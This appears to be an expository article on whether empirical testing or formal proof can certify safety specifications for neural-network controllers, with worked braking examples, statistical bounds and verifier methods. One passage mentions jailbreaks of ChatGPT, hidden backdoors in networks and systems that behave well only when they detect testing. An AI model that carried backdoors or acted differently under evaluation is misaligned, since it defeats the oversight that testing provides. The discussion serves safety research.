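# Whether empirical testing can certify a formal safety specification for a learned system

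## What it means to certify a learned system

A learned system is one whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. It is usually a neural network, alone or inside a larger program. A formal specification is a mathematically exact condition on behaviour that any given system either meets or fails. To certify a system is to give evidence from which it follows that the system meets its specification, with every assumption stated. The evidence can come from running the system, from statistics on many runs, or from a mathematical proof. Which of these can certify a system matters most where a failure can kill someone. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) lists aerial navigation, cars and legged robots among the fields where neural networks already control physical machines.

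### A braking controller and its rule

Suppose a car is approaching a stationary obstacle on a straight road. Twenty times a second, a small neural network receives the distance s to the obstacle in metres and the speed v in metres per second, and returns the braking force f(s, v) in newtons. Its designers want it to obey one rule, that the braking force must be at least b whenever the obstacle is nearer than d, where d is 20 metres and b is 9,000 newtons.

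The *system* here is the function f. The *input space* X is the set of all pairs (s, v) that the controller may receive, for example distances from 0 to 100 metres and speeds from 0 to 15 metres per second. The *specification* is the rule, which concerns only the braking force. Determining whether the car stops in time also requires an *environment model*, a mathematical description of the surroundings. Suppose that the car weighs 1,500 kilograms, that the tyres turn all the commanded force into deceleration, and that the obstacle stays where it is. A force of 9,000 newtons then slows the car by 6 metres per second every second, so from 15 metres per second it needs 15²/(2 × 6) = 18.75 metres to stop. At worst, it travels another 0.75 metres before the controller takes its next reading. In that case the car stops after 19.5 metres, half a metre short of the obstacle.

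If the car arrives at 20 metres per second instead, its stopping distance grows to 33.3 metres, and a controller that follows the rule exactly hits the obstacle. Ice on the road could cause the same collision at the lower speed. Either change makes the environment model false while leaving the rule and the network unchanged.

Research systems have the same parts, but each part is more complicated. *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (2025) describes an emergency braking system that chooses between no braking, light braking and maximum braking, and relies on a neural network to detect the obstacle. If the network misses the obstacle, the car does not brake. Here "nearer than d" describes the road, and the controller may fail to detect it, whereas in the small example it describes the controller's own input. Akinwande and colleagues define a general system of this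 kind by its possible starting states, a law of motion, a neural controller, a set of admissible disturbances, a time horizon and a set of unsafe states for each step. Their definition of safety requires that, under any admissible disturbance, no trajectory enters an unsafe state and every trajectory reaches a goal.

Writing the specification can be the hard part. In *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2017) ask what the exact specification would be for a self-driving car module that distinguishes humans from other objects, and doubt that one is needed. It is often much easier to state a rule for the whole car, such as keeping a minimum distance from every object while in motion.

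### Two forms of specification

The braking rule is a *universal specification*: it must hold for every permitted input, without exception.

> For all (s, v) in X: if s < d, then f(s, v) ≥ b.

A *probabilistic specification* allows violations up to a stated rate. It needs a distribution D over the inputs, ideally the *deployment distribution*, which is the set of probabilities with which inputs occur in real use. Evidence for it usually comes with a level of confidence:

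> The probability that an input drawn from D violates the rule is at most p, with confidence 1 − δ.

The rate p is the certified upper limit on how often the controller violates the specification on the roads it meets. Luck in testing could still produce a certificate when the true violation rate is above p, and δ is the upper limit on the probability of that happening.

The universal form implies the probabilistic one, because a controller that satisfies the rule on all of X has a violation rate of zero under every distribution over X. The probabilistic form does not imply the universal one. Suppose a controller brakes correctly except at speeds between 14.20 and 14.21 metres per second, where it returns a force of zero, and the car is inside 20 metres at such a speed in one reading in two million. With p set at one in a million, the controller meets the probabilistic specification but violates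 the universal one. At twenty readings a second, it errs on average once in every 28 hours of driving.

Lowering p, the bound on the violation rate, does not prove the universal rule. Under a continuous distribution, any single point has probability zero, so a controller that fails at exactly one pair (s, v) has a violation rate of zero but still breaks the rule. Proving the rule from the bound requires another premise, for instance that X is finite and that D gives every input in it a probability greater than p. Even then, the conclusion holds only at the test's confidence level, because there is a chance δ that an unlucky sample misled the testers.

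### Tests, estimates and proofs

A *test* consists of running the system on one input and judging whether the output satisfies the rule. If the judgement is correct, the test shows whether the rule held on that input in that run. If the system is deterministic, the result also applies to later runs on the same input, but not to other inputs.

A *statistical estimate* uses many tests and also assumes that the inputs are drawn independently from a known distribution, or from the real one. Under that assumption, it bounds how often untested inputs violate the rule. Simple formulas give the number of tests required for a given p and δ.

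A *formal proof* starts from a mathematical description of the network, the axioms and rules of a logic, and, if the specification concerns the surroundings, a model of the environment. It shows, without needing to run the system, that the system as described meets the specification on every input. But Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) point out in *No Soundness in the Real World* that a proof about a network in exact arithmetic is not yet a proof about the program that runs on a chip. The University of York's guidance on building assurance arguments, *Verification of the learned model*, allows evidence from either running or analysing a learned model, but those who analyse it must also specify and verify their assumptions about the environment.

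Nobody writes such proofs by hand for a network of any size. A *verifier* is a program that takes a network and a specification and searches for a proof. Szász and colleagues let it give one of three answers: true, false or unknown. A verifier is *sound* if it never approves a system that violates the specification, and *complete* if it approves every system that meets it. In the language of alarms that *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) uses, a sound verifier misses no violation and a complete one raises no false alarm. (Usage varies a little. In *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) a complete verifier must produce either a proof or a counterexample, in finite time, for any network.)

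Soundness and completeness are each easy to achieve alone. A program that answers "unknown" to everything is sound, and a program that approves everything is complete. A more realistic example is a bug hunter, which searches for a violating input and approves the system if it finds none. Szász and colleagues observe that this method is complete if it searches the network as deployed, because it will approve any system that has no violations. It is not sound, because it can miss a violation. A test campaign that approves a system because it found no failures is a verifier of this kind. A sound but incomplete verifier may instead answer "unknown" about a braking controller that obeys its rule everywhere.

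### One failure against any number of passes

Edsger Dijkstra said at a NATO conference in Rome in October 1969 that "Testing shows the presence, not the absence of bugs" (Buxton and Randell, eds., *Software Engineering Techniques*, 1970). He supported this with a calculation in *On the reliability of programs*. His university's machine multiplied pairs of 27-bit numbers, so there were 2⁵⁴ possible multiplications. At 2¹⁴ multiplications a second, trying each one once would have taken about 30,000 years. If each of the braking controller's two readings is a 32-bit number, the controller has up to 2⁶⁴ possible inputs, and testing all 2⁶⁴ at a million a second would take about 585,000 years.

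Testing faces a logical difficulty as well as the large number of inputs. A single input that violates a universal specification refutes it. For example, if the controller returns 4,000 newtons at 12 metres and 9 metres per second, it breaks the rule, however well it behaves on other inputs. Passed tests alone cannot prove that the rule holds. Suppose that the controller f has passed n tests. Define a second controller g that gives the same output as f on those n inputs and a force of zero on every other input nearer than d. It passes the same n tests but violates the rule almost everywhere. Because the test results are identical for both controllers, they entail that the rule holds only when combined with a premise that excludes g, such as that the n inputs were all the inputs there are, or that the output cannot change by more than a known amount between neighbouring inputs.

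Real controllers also fail between the tests, though in less contrived ways than g. In *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025) trained a small network to drive a simulated car behind another car in a single highway lane by braking, idling or accelerating. Their specification was similar to the braking rule: in every state from which braking can still prevent a collision, the network must pick an action that keeps the collision preventable. The network never crashed in 1,000 trials behind a car that braked hard. A verifier then found, in 1.9 hours, 11,059 regions of the input space where the network broke the rule. Simulations from representative points in those regions produced 8,713 crashes with the hard-braking car in front. In 40 cases in that setting, the car crashed even when it braked at once. The researchers traced this to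 the simulator's coarse time steps, but almost all of the network's own crashes remained when they made the steps finer.

If the 1,000 trials were independent, the absence of crashes still supports, with 95 per cent confidence, a crash rate below 0.3 per cent for starting states drawn the same way. The verifier checked states that this sampling had seldom or never produced. Both results can be true of the same network because the trials concern the crash rate, while the verifier's result concerns every input.

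The organisers of the annual competition for neural network verifiers have built this asymmetry into their rules. They generally do not know the right answer to a problem in advance. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) explain in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that when two tools disagree, a reported violation counts as correct if and only if the tool that reported it produces a valid counterexample. The organisers can check a counterexample by running the network on that input, but no single run could show that no violation exists.

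A verifier's soundness is also a universal property, so testing can disprove it but not prove it. *SoundnessBench* (2024) starts from the fact that a verifier may be sound in theory but have bugs in its code. One counterexample to a property the verifier approved exposes the error. If no other tool can find a counterexample, the approval may be right, or a counterexample may exist but be hard to find.

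### Consistency as a universal rule

A proof is only as trustworthy as its axioms, and whether axioms can be trusted is the same kind of question as whether the controller is safe. *Peano arithmetic* (PA) is the standard set of axioms for the natural numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. Under these axioms, 0 is not the successor of any number, different numbers have different successors, and addition and multiplication follow their usual step-by-step rules. PA also includes induction for every property that can be expressed in the language of arithmetic. If 0 has such a property, and n + 1 has it whenever n does, then every number has it.

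A *derivation* in PA is a finite list of formulas, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier formulas by a fixed rule of logic. PA is *consistent* if no derivation ends in a contradiction, such as 0 = 1. Consistency matters to a certifier because in ordinary logic everything follows from a contradiction. If the axioms were inconsistent, one could derive both that the braking controller obeys its rule and that it does not.

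A derivation is a finite text, and one can code finite texts as whole numbers, much as a computer stores a document as a string of bits. The consistency of PA thereby becomes one sentence about numbers, for which logicians write Con(PA). Set beside the braking rule, it looks familiar:

> For all (s, v) in X: if s < d, then f(s, v) ≥ b.
>
> For all natural numbers n: n does not code a PA derivation of 0 = 1.

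Running the controller on one input checks one case of the braking rule. Checking one case of Con(PA) means decoding the number n into a list of lines, checking whether each line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines, and looking at the last line, all of which a short program can do. A single counterexample would refute either sentence. But there are infinitely many numbers, so nobody can establish Con(PA) by checking every case, and the controller has too many inputs for anyone to check in a lifetime. A proof of Con(PA) would have to cover all the cases at once, and Gödel's second incompleteness theorem restricts which axioms are enough for such a proof.

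### Four positions

*Dijkstra's Aircraft* (Brucker, 2016) describes a long, unfinished battle between people who test programs and people who prove things about them. There are four positions on certifying learned systems. The first is to certify by testing, which means running the system on enough suitable inputs to support a stated bound on how often it violates the specification. The second is to certify by proof, accepting only a mathematical demonstration that a model of the system meets the specification on every input. The third is to use proofs for the parts that allow them and tests for the rest. *Formal Methods Meets Testing* (Cleaveland, 2017) has a similar slogan, "Prove If You Can, Test If You Cannot". The fourth is that no general certificate exists, because no method of either kind will settle, for every learned system and every specification that matters, whether the system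 meets it.

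## The case for statistical testing

Advocates of certification by testing point out that regulators already accept some risk from dangerous machines. For example, no regulator requires that an aircraft never fail. In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) cite the aviation rule that a safety-critical function such as flight control may fail with a probability of at most one in a billion (10⁻⁹) per hour of operation. They compare it to a speed limit, which tolerates some accidents for the sake of mobility. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) report that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that just meets the rule has about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure in 30 years. They add that the tolerable rate can be much higher for jobs that people already do badly, such as surgery, where a moderately dependable robot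 would often reduce the present risk.

A tolerable failure rate is a probabilistic specification, and sampling is the obvious way to check one. A specification that allows no failures may be false of every network worth deploying. In *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023) doubt that a perfect machine-learning model exists for any real application, because failures are so easy to find. They contrast this with conventional safety software, which engineers can at least imagine to be perfect. If the braking controller breaks its rule on any input, no sound verifier will approve it, and the useful question is how often it breaks the rule. Bensalem and colleagues measure this as the total probability, in real use, of the inputs that the network gets wrong, which coincides with the "probability of failure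 on demand" in IEC 61508, an international safety standard.

Testing also requires less from the developer. A tester has to run the system and judge its outputs, but does not need to see its weights, the learned numbers that determine a network's behaviour, which companies often keep secret. The number of tests needed for a given rate also does not depend on the size of the network. Levy and Perl put the practical limit of solver-based verification at a few thousand neurons, because the problem is NP-complete and the worst-case running time of every known exact method grows extremely fast with the size of the network. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a workshop that Rajeev Alur organised for the US National Science Foundation, describes statistical verification as more natural than formal verification for systems whose models are uncertain. It adds that ordinary testing and simulation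 provide no guarantees without a statistical argument.

### The zero-failure bound

Suppose the braking controller violates its rule with probability p on an input drawn from D. It passes a single test with probability 1 − p, so if the testers draw n inputs independently, it passes every test with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The testers choose n so that a controller with a violation rate of p or higher has at most a probability δ of passing every test.

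> (1 − p)ⁿ ≤ δ, so n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − p), which is roughly ln(1/δ) / p.

For p = 0.001 and δ = 0.05 this gives 2,995 tests without a failure. Since ln 20 is almost exactly 3, the number of tests needed at 95 per cent confidence is about three divided by the failure rate. The same rule gives the 0.3 per cent figure for the 1,000 crash-free highway trials in the previous section. Raising the confidence from 95 to 99.9 per cent multiplies the number of tests by only 2.3, but a failure rate ten times lower takes ten times as many tests.

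If a controller passes all 2,995 tests, the testers can say that a controller with a violation rate of 0.001 or more would have had less than a 5 per cent chance of passing them all. They cannot say that the rate is below 0.001 with 95 per cent probability, because that would require a probability for each possible rate before testing. They also cannot say that any particular untested input is safe, or that the rule holds on all of X. Their conclusion applies only to this version of the network and to inputs drawn from D, and it assumes that whoever judges the outputs misses no violations. The draws must also be independent, so twenty readings from one second of driving, which are nearly identical, cannot count as twenty tests.

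The arithmetic also assumes a single attempt. If a developer puts twenty networks through the campaign, each with a violation rate of exactly 0.001, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one passes. Readers of a passing network's certificate therefore need to know about the other attempts.

A single failure changes the numbers considerably. A plan that tolerates one failure must make the probability of *at most one* failure small:

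> (1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ ≤ δ.

Allowing one failure raises n from 2,995 to 4,742 for the same p and δ. Testers who stop at 2,995 with one failure can certify only that the violation rate is at most about 0.0016. Starting with the shorter plan and switching to the longer one if a failure turns up gives a bad controller two chances to pass. A controller with a violation rate of exactly 0.001 would then pass 7.6 per cent of the time instead of 5.

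After a controller is repaired, the tests it passed earlier still can't be counted, because the repaired network is a different system. Littlewood and Strigini point out that an attempted repair can introduce a new fault, and they see no way to rule this out except to run the software for a long time again without a failure caused by the repair.

### Tests that may stop at any time

A *sequential test* lets the testers look at the results as they arrive and stop whenever they like, without raising the error rate. In one version, the testers keep a score that starts at 1. After each pass they multiply it by 0.9998/0.999, or about 1.0008, and after each failure by 0.0002/0.001, or 0.2. They issue the certificate if the score ever reaches 20.

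Each multiplier compares two probabilities of the result just seen: its probability if the violation rate is 0.0002, which the testers hope for, and its probability if the rate is 0.001, which they want to exclude. If the true rate is exactly 0.001, the score neither rises nor falls on average:

> 0.999 × (0.9998/0.999) + 0.001 × 0.2 = 1.

If the violation rate is higher than 0.001, the score falls on average. By Ville's inequality, a score that never goes negative and does not rise on average has at most a 5 per cent chance of ever reaching twenty times its starting value. A controller with a violation rate of 0.001 or more therefore has at most a 5 per cent chance of being approved, no matter how long the testers continue or how often they check the score.

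With no failures, the score reaches 20 after 3,743 passes, 748 more than the fixed plan needs. Each failure raises the number of passes required by about 2,011. The advantage is that testers can continue after a failure, or stop early if the controller has little chance of passing, and the stated confidence remains valid.

In *PAC One-Step Safety Certification for Black-Box Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems*, Wu, Wagner and colleagues (2025) suggest using a related tool, the *confidence sequence*, to repair an earlier data-driven method of designing controllers. A confidence sequence is a running series of bounds that all hold at once with the stated confidence. The earlier method used the same error allowance at several stages of one analysis, so the chance of an error somewhere could exceed the stated figure.

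### RoMA and gRoMA

A pass-or-fail test does not record how close the network came to failing. RoMA (Robustness Measurement and Assessment), a tool used in Levy and Perl's certification framework, is meant to use that information. In the framework, a public authority first sets the tolerable failure probability and the range of disturbances, such as glare or sensor noise, that the system must withstand. The developer then uses RoMA and its extension gRoMA to show that the system's failure probability stays within the limit.

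RoMA works on one input at a time, for instance a camera image of a pedestrian:

1. It makes many randomly disturbed copies of the image, all within the permitted range.
2. It runs each copy through the network, which gives every possible label a confidence score, and records the highest score that any wrong label receives.
3. It checks with a standard statistical test, the Anderson–Darling test, whether these scores follow a normal distribution (the bell curve). If they do not, it rescales them with a power transformation and checks again.
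4. It reads off the fitted curve the probability that a random disturbance pushes a wrong label's score over a chosen threshold.

gRoMA extends this to a whole category, such as all images with a pedestrian in them. It draws images at random from the category, keeps those that the network classifies correctly, applies RoMA to each and averages the results. *Hoeffding's inequality*, which limits how far the average of n independent numbers between 0 and 1 is likely to stray from the true mean, supplies the margin of error. The certificate then says that, with the stated confidence, a random disturbance within the permitted range makes the network misclassify such an image with an average probability of at most p. Images that the network gets wrong before any disturbance fall outside this figure. So do attacks, because an attacker does not choose disturbances at random.

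Most of the certificate's strength comes from assuming that the scores follow a bell curve. Suppose that for one image the wrong-label scores average 0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and that the threshold is 0.50. The threshold is six standard deviations above the mean, so RoMA reports a failure probability of about one in a billion. It may do so after only a thousand samples, none of them near 0.50. Now suppose that one disturbance in 100,000 hits a weak spot where the wrong label's score jumps to 0.90. A thousand samples miss the weak spot 99 per cent of the time, and the scores then still look normal. The true failure probability, however, is 10,000 times the reported one. Levy and Perl acknowledge this danger and say that narrow weak spots are common in large networks.

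The evidence for RoMA's accuracy comes from much higher failure rates. In an earlier study that Levy and Perl report, its estimates for aircraft collision-avoidance networks of 300 neurons were within 1 per cent of the exact probabilities, and took under 16 minutes where exact counting took hours. For language models reading text with random typing errors, the scores often failed the normality test, but the estimates were still close. In two cases RoMA estimated the probability of a correct result at 94.44 and 93.94 per cent, against true values of 94.61 and 93.84. An error of 0.17 percentage points is small beside a failure rate of 5 per cent, but it is more than a million times a failure rate of one in a billion. Levy and Perl accept no formal certificate when the scores fail the normality test. They would either narrow the range of disturbances until the scores pass, and flag the rest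 as uncertified, or count every case.

The gRoMA paper's worked example is an emergency braking system with a limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour, divided among glare, scratched lenses and sensor noise. The paper presents it as a proof of concept and reports no measurements. The limit looks out of reach for the method. With 99 per cent confidence and a margin of 10⁻⁹, Hoeffding's inequality requires ln(100)/(2 × 10⁻¹⁸) images, or about 2.3 × 10¹⁸, even if the estimated average failure probability is zero. Plain pass-or-fail tests would need 4.6 billion passes to support the same limit with the same confidence. The units also differ, since the limit is per hour and gRoMA's result is per disturbed image, and a camera takes many images in an hour. A margin of one in a hundred, however, requires only about 23,000 images, and a regulator could ask for that.

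### Sampled barrier certificates

Both methods so far judge a network's outputs one input at a time. Wu and colleagues certify that a moving system stays in a safe set of states, which is closer to what a passenger cares about. Their system moves in steps, and each new state depends on the present state and a random disturbance. The testers don't know the law of motion or the distribution of the disturbances, and can only observe where the system goes next from a given state.

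The method rests on a *barrier certificate*, a function h that is negative at every unsafe state, zero or positive at every safe one, and satisfies one more condition for every safe state x and every disturbance:

> h(next state) ≥ γ · h(x), where γ is a fixed number between 0 and 1.

If x is safe, the right-hand side is at least zero, so the next state is safe too, and so is every later state by the same argument. Nobody can check the condition everywhere for a black box, so Wu and colleagues check it on samples. They take a family of polynomials with m adjustable coefficients, built so that h automatically has the right sign inside and outside the safe set. They draw N safe states at random, observe one next step from each, and use a linear program to look for coefficients that satisfy the condition on all N observations. If it finds them, they accept the system.

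The resulting guarantee is *PAC*, short for "probably approximately correct", and has three layers. With confidence 1 − δ, if the procedure accepts, then for at least a fraction 1 − α₁ of the safe states, the next state is safe with a probability of at least 1 − α₂. The number of samples must satisfy

> N ≥ (2 / (α₁α₂)) × (ln(1/δ) + m + 1).

If α₁ and α₂ are 5 per cent, δ is one in a million and there are four coefficients, N is 15,053. The guarantee assumes that the disturbances at different steps are independent and follow the same distribution, and that the testers sample states from the same distribution they use to measure the fraction. Wu and colleagues use the uniform distribution, so "95 per cent of the safe states" means 95 per cent of those states by volume.

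In one of Wu and colleagues' two-dimensional examples, their procedure accepted the system, and a billion simulated steps from a million random states all stayed safe. It rejected a predator–prey model that does leave its safe set under some disturbances. Testers can get a stronger guarantee from the same number of states if they can return the system to each state and observe its next step several times. With one step from each of 1,000 states, Wu and colleagues could guarantee a safe next step with 80 per cent probability for 80 per cent of the states. Repeating the step ten times from each state raised the probability to 96 per cent for the same share of states.

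Testers can get the one-step guarantee without a barrier. If they observe 5,520 random steps and all of them end in a safe state, the zero-failure bound supports the same statement, with the same α₁, α₂ and δ, from about a third of the samples. The barrier method uses the extra samples to fit h to the data, which gives a function that also limits how fast the system approaches the edge of the safe set.

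The guarantee covers only one step because the system does not stay where the testers sampled it. Up to 5 per cent of the safe states may be exceptions, from which the next step is unsafe more often than α₂ allows, perhaps always. A controller could steer nearly every journey into those exceptions on its first step, and the certificate would still be true. Even with no exceptions, a 95 per cent chance of safety at each step guarantees only a 36 per cent chance over twenty steps, which for the braking controller is one second of driving. Wu and colleagues explain that longer guarantees typically rely on prior knowledge that a black box does not provide, such as a limit on how sharply the behaviour can change between neighbouring states. They propose applying the guarantee again at each step while the system runs. That is reasonable for monitoring, but because the guarantee measures states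 by volume, it still does not establish how often the system visits the exceptions.

### One failure in a billion hours

The classic objection to testing is that the failure rates required in aviation are too low to verify in a practical amount of time. To certify a rate of one failure in a billion hours with 95 per cent confidence, the zero-failure bound requires about three billion hours without a failure, or some 342,000 years. Butler and Finelli (1993) made the same point in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, using a slightly different requirement, a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour flight. A system that just meets this requirement fails on average once in ten billion hours, so testers would wait an average of 1,141,550 years to see a failure with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

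Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion from a Bayesian calculation, in which an observer assigns probabilities to the possible failure rates and updates them on the evidence. If the observer starts with no opinion, a system that has run for t₀ hours without failure has probability t₀/(t + t₀) of running for another t hours without failure. A thousand failure-free hours therefore give only even odds of a thousand more, and even odds of a billion more require a billion failure-free hours first. An observer who already had strong grounds for trusting the system could rely on less testing, but would need evidence for those grounds.

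The problem remains when engineers extrapolate from the fall in a program's failure rate as programmers remove bugs. Butler and Finelli did this for a program whose failure rate per input had fallen from 0.98 to 0.0008 over six recorded stages of debugging. If the trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the aviation target, and finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

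Statistical testing can still demonstrate modest reliability targets. Showing a rate of one failure in 10,000 hours takes about 30,000 failure-free hours, which ten copies of the system can accumulate in four months. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing at its most demanding safety level, but also recognises that ultra-high reliability is hard to demonstrate that way.

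### Shortening the test

The most direct reply is to run many copies at once. A million cars would accumulate three billion hours in about four months. But the copies must all run the same version of the software, in conditions typical of later use, and their owners must report every failure. Any update restarts the count. Few developers have a million copies before the product goes on sale, so in practice the evidence arrives after the public has taken the risk. Littlewood and Strigini accept that such operating records can be impressive. The Bell telephone switches in the United States reportedly stayed within their limit of three minutes of downtime a year until a large outage on 15 January 1990.

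Another idea is to build several versions of the system and use the majority output. If three versions each fail once in 10,000 hours, and fail independently, two of them will fail together only about three times in 100 million hours, and testers only need to measure each version's failure rate. The weak point is the assumption of independence. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found that the versions failed together far more often than independence predicts. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are harder than others, so one version's failure makes another's more likely even if their programmers never met.

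Simulation attacks the number of hours directly. Butler and Finelli assumed that testing a flight-control system takes about as long as using it, and they agreed that a slow system which testers can run quickly is another matter. The braking controller is a small function, and its rule is a simple inequality. At twenty readings a second, or 72,000 an hour, the limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour corresponds to about 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁴ per reading, which takes some 2.2 × 10¹⁴ passes. A thousand processors, each testing a million readings a second, would finish in two and a half days. (A network that reads camera images is much slower to run, and someone or something must decide what each image really shows.)

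So small a controller can therefore be tested enough times, but the simulator must produce each reading as often as real roads do. Suppose a situation arises once in 100 million hours of driving, the controller always fails in it, and the simulator omits it. The true failure rate is then at least ten times the limit, and no number of simulated passes will reveal it. To check that the simulator omits no such situation, its builders would need records of hundreds of millions of hours on real roads.

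*Importance sampling* reduces the number of tests further by concentrating on inputs where failures are likely. The testers choose a distribution to draw inputs from, and weight each failure by the ratio of the input's real probability to its probability in the test. The braking rule allows a simple version, because only readings with an obstacle nearer than 20 metres can violate it. Suppose one reading in 10,000 is of this kind, and the testers draw only from those, in their real proportions. Then 2,995 passes certify a violation rate of at most 0.001 among the near readings, and so at most one in ten million among all readings. Certifying the second rate by sampling from all readings would take 30 million tests. This reduction depends on the one-in-10,000 figure. If the car drives mostly in city traffic and the true share is one in a hundred, the violation rate could be a hundred times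 the certified rate.

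## The case for formal proof

Advocates of proof want evidence that, unlike a statistical certificate, does not depend on the distribution of inputs. In their view, an argument for a universal rule such as the braking rule must cover every input, including those nobody thought to try. Such an argument also holds when someone picks inputs to cause a failure.

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, make this case for AI systems in general. Evaluators spent several months on ChatGPT, and users still found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. A developer could also hide a backdoor in a network, an input pattern that sets off bad behaviour, and make it cryptographically hard to find for anyone who does not know the pattern. Nor would tests expose a system that recognises the test environment and behaves well only there. Dalrymple and colleagues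 point to civil engineering as a precedent. About a quarter of the bridges from the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a better theory of structures has since brought the failure rate below 0.4 per cent per decade. (That theory gave engineers calculations with safety margins, which is a good deal less than a proof.)

### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues call a system *guaranteed safe* if it comes with a quantitative guarantee that rests on a world model (their name for the environment model), a safety specification and a verifier. The safety specification usually concerns the system's effects on its surroundings. For the braking car, the specification could be that the car stops short of the obstacle. The verifier would have to cover every permitted starting distance and speed.

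A world model does not have to predict everything. If a pedestrian might step into the road, the modellers can let the pedestrian move in any direction at up to, say, three metres per second, and the verifier must then prove the rule for every such movement. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend this treatment for human behaviour because they doubt that anyone can model people both accurately and in a form that an auditor can read. They also allow for errors in the model: if it is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a proof covering n steps supports a real probability of safety of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at one in a million and twenty steps a second, this lower bound is 93 per cent for one hour of driving, so a useful proof about the braking car would need a much better model.

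Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part of the programme on a scale. World models range from a trained black-box simulator to a model proved to be a sound abstraction of physical law. Specifications range from the intuitions of human judges to a complete encoding of everything people might want. Verifiers range from level 0 to level 10, with ad hoc testing at level 1 and automated searches for failures in the middle. Only levels 8 to 10 provide what they consider strong guarantees. A level 8 verifier measures how much of the input space it has not yet covered. A level 9 verifier gives a sound upper bound on the probability of failure, which may be zero. At level 10, the proof is also short enough for people to read.

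Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, who both co-wrote the 2024 paper, had proposed a stricter version in 2023. They would start with hardware, giving sensors, memory and processors each a physics-based proof of compliance, and build larger systems whose proofs rely on those of their components. They would also replace neural networks in deployed systems with ordinary programs, which are easier to verify. AI would write these programs directly or extract them from a trained network. Their early targets include a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens.

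By 2026 the verifier is the part with the clearest measured progress, thanks to the annual verifier competition. Most specifications in the competition concern only a network's inputs and outputs, so they need no world model. One exception is a set of control tasks with two to six state variables, in which the law of motion is built into the network under test. Dalrymple and colleagues' examples also included household robots and medical advisers, and nothing in the 2026 competition resembles those.

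### A proof by hand

A network with two inputs is enough to show what a verifier does. Let x₁ and x₂ lie between 0 and 1, and let

> y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁).

A *ReLU* is a unit that outputs its input if the input is positive, and zero otherwise. The specification is that y ≤ 1.5 for every permitted pair.

*Interval propagation* sends ranges through the network instead of single numbers. The difference x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, so the ReLU that receives it outputs a value between 0 and 1. The same holds for the other ReLU, so their sum lies between 0 and 2. Since 2 is more than 1.5, this does not prove the specification. It does not refute it either, because y may never reach 2. The bound is loose because the method treats the two units separately, although x₁ − x₂ and x₂ − x₁ can never both be positive.

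A verifier can recover that information by splitting the problem into two cases. If x₁ ≥ x₂, then ReLU(x₂ − x₁) is zero and y = x₁ − x₂, which is at most 1. If x₁ < x₂, then ReLU(x₁ − x₂) is zero and y = x₂ − x₁, which is also at most 1. Every input falls under one of these cases, so y ≤ 1 everywhere and the specification holds. If the specification had been y ≤ 0.9, the verifier could have refuted it with the input (1, 0), where y = 1.

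Modern verifiers usually try something sharper than intervals before they split. Write z for x₁ − x₂. For z between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) never exceeds (z + 1)/2, the straight line that joins its values at the two ends. The other unit receives −z, so

> y ≤ (z + 1)/2 + (−z + 1)/2 = 1.

*Linear bound propagation* carries such lines through the network layer by layer, and here it proves the specification without any split. It is not always enough. If the network also adds ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) to its output, the lines give only y ≤ 2, although the true maximum is still 1. Splitting on the sign of x₁ + x₂ − 1 leaves the bound at 2 in one half. Splitting on the sign of x₁ − x₂ instead lowers it to 1.5 in both halves, which completes the proof. On large networks, the choice of split can decide whether a verifier finishes in time.

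*Branch and bound* combines these steps. The verifier computes bounds for the whole input region and stops if they prove the specification. Otherwise it looks for a violating input. If it finds none, it splits the region in two, either by the sign of one ReLU's input or by halving the range of one network input, and repeats the process on each part. The result is a proof if the bounds prove the specification on every part, a counterexample if the search finds one, and "unknown" if time runs out. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the year's best tools combine linear bounds with branch and bound and run on graphics processors, which can bound many parts at once.

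### Why the worst case doubles

A verifier may have to split the problem into two cases at any ReLU whose input can have either sign, so n such units can produce up to 2ⁿ cases. Once every sign is fixed, the network is linear, and a standard linear program finds its maximum quickly. The difficulty is the number of cases, which could reach about 2 × 10⁹⁰ with 300 such units.

Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that deciding whether a ReLU network has an input that violates a given specification is NP-complete. Running the network on a violating input quickly confirms the violation, but finding such an input is at least as hard as 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether true-or-false variables can satisfy a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c".

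In the network version of the puzzle, 1 stands for true and 0 for false. The unit ReLU(c − a − b) outputs 1 when a and b are false and c is true, which is the only combination that breaks this clause, and 0 otherwise. A network with one such unit per clause, plus units that penalise inputs strictly between 0 and 1, has a total output of zero exactly when the input satisfies every clause. A verifier that could quickly decide every specification for every such network could therefore solve every 3-SAT problem quickly. Thousands of scheduling, packing and design problems reduce to 3-SAT, and nobody has found a fast method that works on all of them.

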